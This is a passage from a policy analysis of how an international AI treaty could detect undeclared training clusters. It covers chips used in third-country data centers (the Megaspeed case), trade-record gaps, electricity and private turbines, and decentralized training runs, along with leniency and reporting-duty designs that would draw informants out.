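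A treaty organization could avoid most of these problems by paying from its own budget. It could publish a fixed scale of awards, based on the number of chips found, for information that leads inspectors to an undeclared cluster, and pay as soon as inspectors found the chips. A dealer in China who had broken no law could claim the money without needing immunity. A broker who had helped with the breach could receive a smaller sum and a written promise, binding on every member state, that no prosecutor would use the report against him.

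## Data centers hosted in a third country

A developer that cannot bring advanced chips into its own country can use them abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025).

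The engineers may well have broken no law. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use foreign data centers, apart from certain banned uses and blacklisted customers. The practice is also widespread. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

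The same arrangement could hide a breach of an AI treaty. A developer in one country could secretly train a forbidden model in a second country, on chips owned by a firm from a third.

### Counting across borders

Suppose the developer rents the undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents from a foreign cloud firm, which keeps it in a third country (the host country). The only parties are still the developer and the cloud firm, as when everyone is in one country.

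The governments can change this result, because a firm does not count as a separate party if a government backs the breach and can order the firm to stay silent. A host government could silence the landlord, the local technicians and any manager who lives in the country. It has much less power over directors who live in the cloud firm's home country and could go to prosecutors there.

| Governments that back the breach | Private parties an offer could reach | Host government's likely role |
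|---|---|---|
| none | developer, cloud firm | possible reporter |
| the developer's | cloud firm | possible reporter |
| the host's | developer, and the cloud firm if its directors live elsewhere | protector |
| the developer's and the host's | cloud firm, if its directors live elsewhere | protector |
| all three | none | protector |

The table assumes that the cloud firm is independent of the developer's country. A registered address, even an American one, does not prove that. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, used corporate and trade records to map the owners behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips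 Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). If the cloud firm's true owners answer to the government that backs the developer, no private party in the table's second row is left to report the breach.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Grunewald calls it "nominally Singaporean", with deep ties to China, and writes that it bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting out the chips was generally lawful at the time. American authorities have made a serious allegation, untested in court, that some of the chips went to China.

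The suspicion arises partly because, according to press reports, Megaspeed's recorded imports came to at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in transit, in storage, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or sold to another company in the region. If each was at least as fast as an H100, they would be enough for five clusters of 10,000 chips.

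According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nothing in the statement suggests that a partner or an employee had confessed, although governments often conceal informants.

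Several inquiries were open at the start of December 2026.

| Who is inquiring | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | possible crimes by Megaspeed | no public charges |
| US Commerce Department | possible export violations | put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23 |
| Singapore's government | Megaspeed | continuing |
| Three committees of the US House of Representatives | risk to national security | asked Nvidia's chief executive to a closed briefing on November 18 |
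| Megaspeed's American law firm | the company's chips and its compliance | company announced it in November |

Singapore's prime minister confirmed the country's inquiry the day after the blacklisting, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export law seriously. It has hired the law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Inspectors would have to check such a census themselves, since auditors in the Super Micro case allegedly counted replicas.

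The two governments have not cooperated smoothly. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. The tracker also records an allegation by unnamed officials that Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the Commerce investigators about the case in August 2025, and that the investigators declined a meeting. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". Whether or not the allegation is true, Nvidia was both an important witness and a large supplier to the suspect, which is a good reason for a treaty's inspectors to count chips themselves.

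If chips did go to China, a few people must know how, including whoever arranged the shipments. The best time to offer them immunity would have been June 2025, just after the inspection, when everyone involved knew investigators were close. Megaspeed was blacklisted seventeen months later. Until then, the Commerce Department could have promised to keep the first company to confess off the list, which might matter more than a fine to a cloud firm that needs Nvidia's chips. Now it can offer Megaspeed only removal from the list.

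### When two countries' trade records disagree

Customs records can reveal a suspicious trade without any informant, because two governments usually record the same shipment. Isabel Juniewicz compared China's records with Malaysia's in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

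Import and export figures like these rarely match exactly. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, and goods that pass through another port may appear under different countries in the two sets of records. Freight cannot explain a sixfold difference, but routing or classification might explain part of it. The analysis therefore treats the gap as consistent with smuggling, not as proof of it. If the whole $3.2 billion were AI servers at the price in the Super Micro case, they would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

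The gap probably exists because the trade is illegal in only one of the two countries. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs about a shipment of restricted chips, but can declare it honestly in China, where importing it is legal. If both countries banned undeclared shipments, as an AI treaty would require, the smuggler would have to deceive both, and their records might agree again. Comparing trade records will work best for detecting shipments made before a treaty, or through countries that have not joined it.

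A gap in national totals does not identify the shipper. Investigators would still need company records or someone willing to talk. Announcing the gap could make someone more likely to come forward, because every firm that had shipped servers by that route would see a greater risk of being caught.

### The American rule on remote access

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Commerce Department decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A data center abroad could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not lawfully have bought them. On November 16, 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule that greatly narrows this freedom and took effect three days later. The bureau describes the rule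 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop data centers in third countries from undermining the limits on shipping chips.

The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that the center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts to online customers are exempt.

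The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one.

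This is far too high for a strict AI treaty. In about a month, 760 H100s running at half their rated speed would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A developer with three months would need only about a third as many chips. The draft's limit on unmonitored chips is 16 H100-equivalents, nearly fifty times lower.

### How "knowledge" makes a host a participant

American export regulations define knowledge to include willful blindness and awareness that something is highly probable. A chip seller that ignores clear signs of who will use a data center could therefore violate the regulations even if no one tells it who the user is.

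If a data center starts serving restricted customers above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Until November 2026, a Malaysian host could usually rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese developer without breaking American law. If it makes the same deal now without a license, it breaks that law, and an American offer of leniency could apply to it.

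The rule also requires data centers and chip sellers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, which makes it harder for a host to remain ignorant. A host may be unable to tell what its customer is training, but it can usually identify the customer's parent company. Its ownership records would help show whether a customer had deceived it.

Hosts that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". This resembles the registration amnesty suggested for smuggled chips but is less reassuring. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau makes contestable claims in the rule about whether earlier such arrangements were legal. A host that applies has to describe its Chinese customers to the agency that might penalize it for having served them. To get hosts to come forward, a treaty would have to promise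 that nobody would use a registration as evidence about past conduct.

American law has unusual reach over data centers in third countries because most advanced chips depend on American technology. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. As long as that gap lasts, the United States can threaten nearly any large host with penalties, and so can offer leniency to a host that confesses. It could do much less about a data center that uses Chinese chips.

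The rule is still a poor model for a treaty in one respect, because it depends on the customer's country. An American developer could rent the same Malaysian chips for a forbidden run without breaking it. Under a treaty, hosts would need the same duties toward customers from every member country.

### When a host government would report

A host government cannot be prosecuted, so ordinary leniency does not apply to it. But it still has a lot to gain or lose, because data centers bring investment and tax revenue and depend on continued access to foreign chips.

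Malaysia's behavior suggests that the threat of losing access to advanced American chips works. *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (The Diplomat, June 2025) argued that the country would probably have to extend its trade law, or pass new rules, to cover rented AI computing. In July, under American pressure, Malaysia announced that shipments of advanced American AI chips would need a permit. The American senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote that Malaysian officials had begun to act against smuggling "to ensure continued access to advanced U.S. chips".

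Under the permit rule, Malaysia has since intercepted a shipment of servers containing AI chips that had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another.

A scandal can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. In mid-November, as Malaysia's data center industry waited for new American controls, banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The American rule then required licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate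 evasion. Those countries could face import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

These threats give a host government a strong reason to look for breaches but a weaker reason to announce them. A foreign bank or chip seller may treat a breach that officials uncovered the same as one they had tolerated. If the discovery will hurt the country no matter who reveals it, the government has the same reason to stay silent as a cloud firm that owns part of its customer.

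A treaty could reduce this problem by promising that governments will keep their access to chips if they report a breach on their territory within a few days. The promise should not cover a government that took part in the breach and reported it only when inspectors were about to find out. It would also have to be public, because bankers and chip sellers need to know that a reported breach will not lead to a ban.

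Some host governments would protect the breach anyway. One might depend more on the developer's country for investment than on the United States for chips, or want a share of the forbidden model. It could protect the breach simply by refusing inspectors entry. American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, and they could not lawfully have carried out the inspection without Singapore's consent. A treaty should therefore require a country to give inspectors a standing right of entry before it can receive large numbers of chips. Refusing them entry would then be a breach that other governments could see.

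### Whose promise binds whom

Suppose a manager in Singapore ran an undeclared cluster in Malaysia for a Chinese developer, using American chips, and now wants to confess. Under present law, the same conduct could be a different offense in each country, and no country can grant leniency for an offense under another's law.

| Country that receives the confession | What it could forgive | What would remain |
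|---|---|---|
| United States | export charges, fines, the trade blacklist | any fraud in Singapore, any permit offense in Malaysia |
| Singapore | fraud | American charges and the blacklist, any permit offense in Malaysia |
| Malaysia | permit and customs offenses | American charges and the blacklist, any fraud in Singapore |
| China | probably nothing, because the rental seems to break no Chinese law | everything in the other three |

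The chip smuggling cases have led to different charges in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan. An informant with immunity from American export charges could still be charged in Singapore for lying to a server maker.

A generous offer from one government may fail, even if that government keeps its word, because the firm risks penalties in other countries. Suppose the United States imposes half of the penalty in the reporting model's basic example and other countries impose the rest. If a confession to the United States is certain to reach the other countries, the manager's firm does better to stay silent unless the chance that someone else will report exceeds 52 percent, compared with 4.8 percent under complete immunity. If there is an even chance that the other countries will learn of the confession, the threshold is 29 percent.

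The confession itself can also be an offense. Chinese law bars companies from handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. The Tinners' work for American intelligence was also an offense in Switzerland. A technician in the developer's country who sent server logs to inspectors abroad could face similar charges, even if the report was lawful where the inspectors received it.

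Immunity helps an informant less when the act is legal where they live. Countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, so an informant who stays at home may be safe. American immunity could still help someone who wants to travel, use international banks or buy chips.

A treaty could deal with much of this by requiring every member state to adopt the same offenses and honor a promise of immunity given by any other member. The promise would have to cover related offenses, such as fraud and false customs declarations, since they are often the easiest to prosecute. It should also protect informants from punishment for handing over evidence.

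The members would also need one shared queue for confessions. Without it, the developer could confess first in China and the cloud firm first in Singapore, and each could claim the immunity meant for only one of them. The treaty organization could record the time of every confession, whichever government received it, and tell both governments who confessed first.

Under mutual recognition, a government that wanted to protect a favored developer could accept a token confession, grant the developer immunity and block prosecution everywhere else. The promise of immunity should therefore bind other members only after the informant has given the full evidence to the treaty's inspectors and they have confirmed it, for example by finding the cluster. Until then the promise would be provisional, and other members could investigate but could not use the informant's own statement against the informant.

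Countries outside the treaty would remain free to prosecute an informant, so inspectors should explain which governments are bound by the leniency offer before taking any statement. European competition authorities let companies confess orally, partly to avoid creating a document that claimants in American lawsuits could demand. Treaty inspectors could also take oral statements from a host whose data center is in a country that has not joined, and could check the account against import records or the machines before writing down the informant's name.

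## Electricity suppliers and private power plants

A hidden data center needs electricity, and whoever supplies it can measure how much it uses. The supplier may be a conspirator, or it may be unwitting but hold records that would interest an inspector. The developer may also generate its own power and have no outside supplier. In the counting example, the utility was unwitting in all three arrangements, since it could deliver the power without learning that the cluster was undeclared.

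### What a utility can see

The example cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws on the order of 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, the average use of more than 100,000 American homes. Teague and colleagues estimate 70 megawatts for the same number of chips alone, and about 150 with servers and network equipment.

A utility knows how large a customer's load is, how much it varies over the day and when the customer asked for a connection. A new 10-megawatt connection usually requires new equipment, so the utility's engineers would normally hear of the project well before the chips arrived. A cluster that trains a model around the clock draws unusually steady power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night.

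A large, steady load doesn't prove that anyone is training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run day and night. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, and most of these data centers may have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity, though its share has probably grown since.

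Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, because they are also halls full of computers running at high load. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 of them in the United States in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). It could estimate the maximum power use of 101, which came to 10,275 megawatts in total, an average of about 100 megawatts each. Two mines on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Texas may each need up to 500 megawatts. A utility that believed its new customer was mining Bitcoin would not find a load of 10 or even 100 megawatts unusual.

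Many cryptocurrency miners cut their power use when electricity is expensive, and some grid operators pay them to do so during peak demand. A developer rushing to finish a forbidden model would be reluctant to stop, so a supposed mine that never cut back would be worth inspecting. This would be only weak evidence, though, because the EIA had too little data to say how steadily mines normally run.

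The EIA's search also shows how little anyone uses what utilities know. The agency compiled its list from trade publications, company reports, news articles, web searches and miners' replies to members of Congress, and had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites. According to Truthout, data on the larger mines' power use is often hidden in private contracts with utilities. The agency planned a mandatory monthly survey but later discontinued it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* lists better tracking only as an option for the federal government. These mines mostly operated openly, so a hidden cluster would be harder to find by the same methods.

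### The size at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten compared what satellites and power records could find at different cluster sizes. The table combines their assessment with the 130-megawatt estimate for the largest cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Customers with similar loads | Found if nobody hides it? | Found if somebody does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
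| 100,000 | 130 MW | large cooling-tower arrays | smelters, the larger cryptocurrency mines | yes | probably, but not certainly |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | paper mills, university campuses | mostly | doubtful |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | poorly | unlikely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | millions of businesses | no | no |

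Detecting a cluster by satellite depends on its cooling equipment. Cooling towers are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually stand beside very large buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers next to it looks out of place. A cluster a tenth of that size can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hotel.

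Joshua Clymer's image classifier, mentioned earlier, fits this account but adds little certainty. The four small data centers it missed drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the range where the cooling equipment changes. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

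Public searches have found much less. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has warned, according to 404 Media, that some data centers will be too obscure to find and that many are below 100 megawatts. "Mostly detectable" describes what a well-funded search could achieve, and nobody has yet attempted one.

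Newer chips will make the search harder because they need less power for the same amount of computing, and satellites and meters detect power use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computing equipment. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. That would cut the power for each H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At the later rate, 10 megawatts would run almost 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of the example cluster.

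The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to locate every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by the tenth day and every cluster above 100 by the hundredth. Satellites and electricity meters find few clusters this small, so meeting these deadlines would depend on honest declarations, sales records and informants. Inspectors would also investigate all sites with very high or unusual power use, including smelters and desalination plants, and interview people who build and maintain data centers.

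Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could in principle estimate a site's computing from its energy use, but that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. Utility records are also useless if a government that owns the grid withholds them. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that if a developer splits a cluster among many small sites, none of them stands out.

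### A data center with its own turbines

A developer that generates its own power leaves nothing in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any size. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators may make the practice normal, so that a private power plant would arouse little suspicion.

The best-documented current example is xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, which gets power from a gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 gas turbines there between August and December 2025 without the air permit that federal law requires. The plant had 46 turbines by May, according to Gizmodo, and Route Fifty reported 57 in June in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven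 lawsuit* (2026).

Whether xAI broke the law is still in dispute. Rozier's *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* reports that Mississippi officials had told the company in a letter that it needed no permit because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". The Justice Department has taken xAI's side, but a federal court denied the government's attempt to have the case dismissed, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

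Outsiders learned about the plant in several ways. State officials knew because they had written to xAI about the permit. Neighbors could hear it, and one nurse who lives less than a mile away has had to wear earplugs at night. Earthjustice says thermal drone footage, which it credits to the news outlet Floodlight, showed unpermitted turbines running almost two weeks after the federal environmental agency ruled that such turbines need permits. The figure of 57 turbines came from court filings.

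This is an easy case, because xAI did not hide the data center and has boasted about how quickly it built it. A 10-megawatt cluster would need only one or a few turbines, which would make less noise than 57 and could stand unnoticed beside a factory. Even so, the case shows that neighbors can raise the first suspicion about a site, which is difficult for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors that can pick up the noise and vibration of a hidden site, but inspectors have to place them nearby, so the sensors can only confirm a suspicion. People who live nearby need no equipment, and Wasil and colleagues include local residents among possible whistleblowers.

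Permit records can miss private power plants. Gizmodo reports that the Mississippi regulator knew about the turbines but treated them as exempt, so nobody was monitoring their pollution. A treaty inspector who searched for air permits would have found none for these turbines. Smaller plants may also fall below permit thresholds. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 63 tons each. The strictest federal permit applies to sources that could emit 250 tons or more a year, so a plant with three such turbines might not need one, although other rules could still apply.

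Environmental penalties would not deter a developer either. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). That would total about $11 million over a three-month training run, while Epoch AI puts the cost of the Omaha data center at $9 billion.

### Who would know enough to confess

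On-site generation replaces the utility with a turbine maker or rental firm, a gas supplier, an installer and usually a permit office. In the bought arrangement, this raises the number of parties on the list from fourteen to seventeen. The number that could use an offer of leniency stays at four, because none of the added parties has to know that the cluster is undeclared.

| Party | What it normally learns | Could it have something to confess? |
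|---|---|---|
| Utility | size and steadiness of the load, address, date of connection | only if it hides the customer |
| Turbine maker or rental firm | capacity, buyer, delivery address | only if it falsifies the sale |
| Gas supplier | amount of fuel, steadiness of demand, address | only if it hides the customer |
| Installer and repair crew | the layout of the site and perhaps the computers | sometimes |
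| Permit office | capacity, owner, location | no, unless an official is complicit |
| Independent power plant next door | the customer and its whole load | yes, if it conceals the sale |
| Neighbors | noise, heat, deliveries | no |

A power plant the developer owns adds no independent party to a secret breach. xAI owns MZX Tech, which owns the Southaven plant, so the same people would decide whether either company confessed. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some American aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power even a very large cluster without an outside supplier.

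The installer is the most likely of the new parties to suspect a breach, because its crew sees what the turbines power and may return to repair them. But a technician who recognizes an AI data center still doesn't know whether its owner has declared it. Inspectors could let contractors look up whether an address is a declared site. An installer who found that the site wasn't declared and kept working would then know about the breach and have a reason to accept immunity.

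An independent power plant next to the cluster could be an accomplice. American cryptocurrency miners have often moved next to underused plants, and one in Pennsylvania buys its power directly from the nuclear station beside it. The US Energy Information Administration collects generation figures from nearly every power plant in the country. Generation at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania rose sharply from 2021, when miners arrived. The agency already knew about the miners from news articles and company reports, so the figures only confirmed their presence.

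If the owner of such a plant secretly supplied the example cluster, it would have to report the extra generation or falsify its figures, and falsifying them would be an offense it could later confess. At an assumed price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour, three months of power for the cluster would bring in about $1.75 million before fuel costs. A fine of $17.5 million would then be at least ten times the gain, as in the basic example of the reporting model. Staying silent would no longer be in the owner's financial interest once it put the chance of exposure, by inspectors or another participant, at about 10 percent.

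### Why a duty to report fits better

Most of these suppliers don't need immunity because they have done nothing wrong. They hold useful records, so a treaty should require them to hand those records over. The duty should cover facts such as the address, capacity, customer and date, and inspectors should decide what is suspicious. A utility that had to judge whether a customer was training AI would often guess wrong, and might report every customer to protect itself.

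Such a duty has precedents. Truthout notes that American law already allows the EIA to require any company with "major energy consumption" to disclose its power use. In Texas, large customers that join the grid operator's demand-reduction program must tell the state how much power they expect to need over the next five years.

The threshold would have to balance coverage against the number of reports. At 10 megawatts, inspectors would receive perhaps a few thousand names worldwide, including factories, and could look into each one. At 1 megawatt, the list could include up to 30,000 data centers, plus many hospitals, hotels and cold stores. Inspectors could not visit them all, but they could compare the list with the declared data centers and with records of chip sales. A lower threshold makes sense for generators at sites without a grid connection, because there are fewer of them and no utility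 to provide a second record. Federal emission standards for turbines start at 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, which at one-third efficiency yields about 1 megawatt of electricity. Registering generators of that size and above would cover the power for clusters of roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The same records would help inspectors check data centers that developers have declared, a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. A site with 5,000 H100s should draw about 6 megawatts, so if the meter shows 16 megawatts, inspectors have reason to look for thousands of undeclared chips. The comparison is unreliable where old and new chips share a building, because their power use differs greatly.

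Reports should be due when a customer requests a connection or orders a turbine, because a monthly survey like the one the EIA planned might not provide its first figures on a three-month training run until a third of the run was over. Suppliers' announcements could fill some gaps, since Baker and colleagues suggest that public statements and private documents from data center suppliers could help reveal hidden sites.

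A reporting duty would also make leniency more useful. A utility manager who agreed to leave a customer off the list would be breaking the law personally, and so would a turbine dealer who gave a false delivery address. Each would then have an offence to confess in return for leniency, and the developer would have one more partner who might expose it.

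## Training spread across many small computer owners

A developer could avoid needing a large power connection by spreading the training over many small sites or other people's machines. Satellites and electricity meters would then detect very little. Even if hundreds of owners took part, usually far fewer people could use an offer of leniency to report the breach.

### How distant machines train one model

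Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In a data center, the chips divide up the training text and combine their corrections to the parameters after every step, over connections thousands of times faster than a household's. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

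In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method that lets machines work longer between exchanges. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different text, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The sites then send each other only the total change, average their changes, update their copies and repeat. With up to 500 steps between exchanges, the researchers saw only a small loss of quality. Later versions also compress what the sites send.

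The copies of the model drift apart while the sites work alone, which wastes some of the computing. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result.

Another approach divides the model itself, so each machine holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to a machine that holds the next ones. People can then contribute graphics cards that are too small for the whole model. No contributor has a complete model that they could show an inspector, whereas with DiLoCo every site does.

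### The largest public runs

The table lists four public runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. The compute figures for Consilience and Pluralis-8B are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text).

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Contributors | Training compute | Share of the draft treaty's 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
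| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6% |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | approved sites only | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | at least 70, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330, mostly with consumer cards | about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3% |

All four exceed 10^22 FLOP but fall below the level that the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban, so the draft would have allowed them only with advance approval and inspectors present.

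Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that each site trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The finished model roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. The newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*, 2026) said the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned now.

Other runs are larger by some measures. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines, but they mostly generated practice answers to further train an existing model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes training a model with 100 billion parameters on single chips scattered around the world, though this was only an early stage of training.

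In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished a few months later, is in the same range, and the compute of leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. The gap has therefore probably not narrowed, unless a larger run has succeeded since. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a larger run.

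### One operator with many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes between a large company that trains one model across several of its own data centers and a community that trains one together over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates the first kind with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The company would still be one party. So would a violator who kept machines in a hundred rented rooms, because the landlords need not know what the machines are doing.

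More sites need more staff who might talk, so Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private violators, though not against states.

But a small run needs few extra staff. In Rahman's simulations, a run the size of GPT-5's needs thousands of sites, while one just past the draft treaty's limit needs only a handful, which a few trusted employees could look after.

### Open projects

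Most training spread across many computer owners is public. Covenant AI ran its project on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and has released intermediate and final versions of the model. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, published its code and a dashboard showing the run. CrowdGPT, a much smaller project, publishes its starting model, a file of about one gigabyte, with a digital fingerprint so that anyone can check a copy. If a project like these broke a treaty, inspectors could learn most of what they needed online, so offering a contributor immunity would help them little.

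An investigator could also join a training run. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B accepted anyone with suitable hardware, which for Pluralis-8B could be a consumer graphics card. In Covenant-72B, every participant could see where the others stored their updates, and Lidin and colleagues worked out from the ledger that at least 70 had contributed. The ledger identifies only accounts, so inspectors would still have to trace their owners.

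The same openness makes it risky to recruit strangers for a secret run. If one in 200 people who answered an invitation worked for the inspectors, a pool of 200 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. A careful organizer would admit only people it already trusted, and would probably have fewer participants as a result.

### Two hundred owners, ten of whom know

Suppose an organizer assembles 200 owners, each of whom lends a server with eight H100s. If the chips run at half their rated speed, and the distance between them wastes half that work, the pool would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The organizer tells 190 of the owners that inspectors have approved the run, but the other ten know this is false.

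The table uses the reporting model's basic example, in which the penalty is ten times the gain and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding the breach. The table leaves out the organizer, who is unlikely to confess.

| Who the designer counts | Chance of at least one report, if each has a 1% chance of reporting | Distrust of each other owner at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| all 200 owners | 87% | 0.02% |
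| the ten who know | 10% | 0.5% |

Counting all the owners therefore makes exposure look almost certain when it is unlikely. Even the second row is optimistic, because it assumes the ten know about one another. If the organizer recruited them separately, each might think the organizer was the only other person who knew. An owner would then keep quiet unless the chance of the organizer confessing exceeded 4.8 percent.

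The model also assumes that any report exposes everyone involved. In a pool, an owner who confesses can identify the organizer but perhaps none of the other owners. Owners therefore have less to fear from one another than cartel members do, and the organizer's records are the greater threat to them. After finding a pool, inspectors should announce that they have its payment or membership list and give the owners a short time to come forward.

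Penalties need not be a problem, because inspectors could confiscate an owner's server. The server cost about $250,000, roughly 15 times the approximately $17,000 that the owner would earn by lending it for a month at $3 per chip-hour. Inspectors could also collect this penalty on the spot, unlike a fine on a small trading firm. A penalty of that size lowers the threshold from 4.8 to 1.6 percent, but the threshold rises to 5.4 percent if the owner thinks inspectors have only a 1 percent chance of tracing the server.

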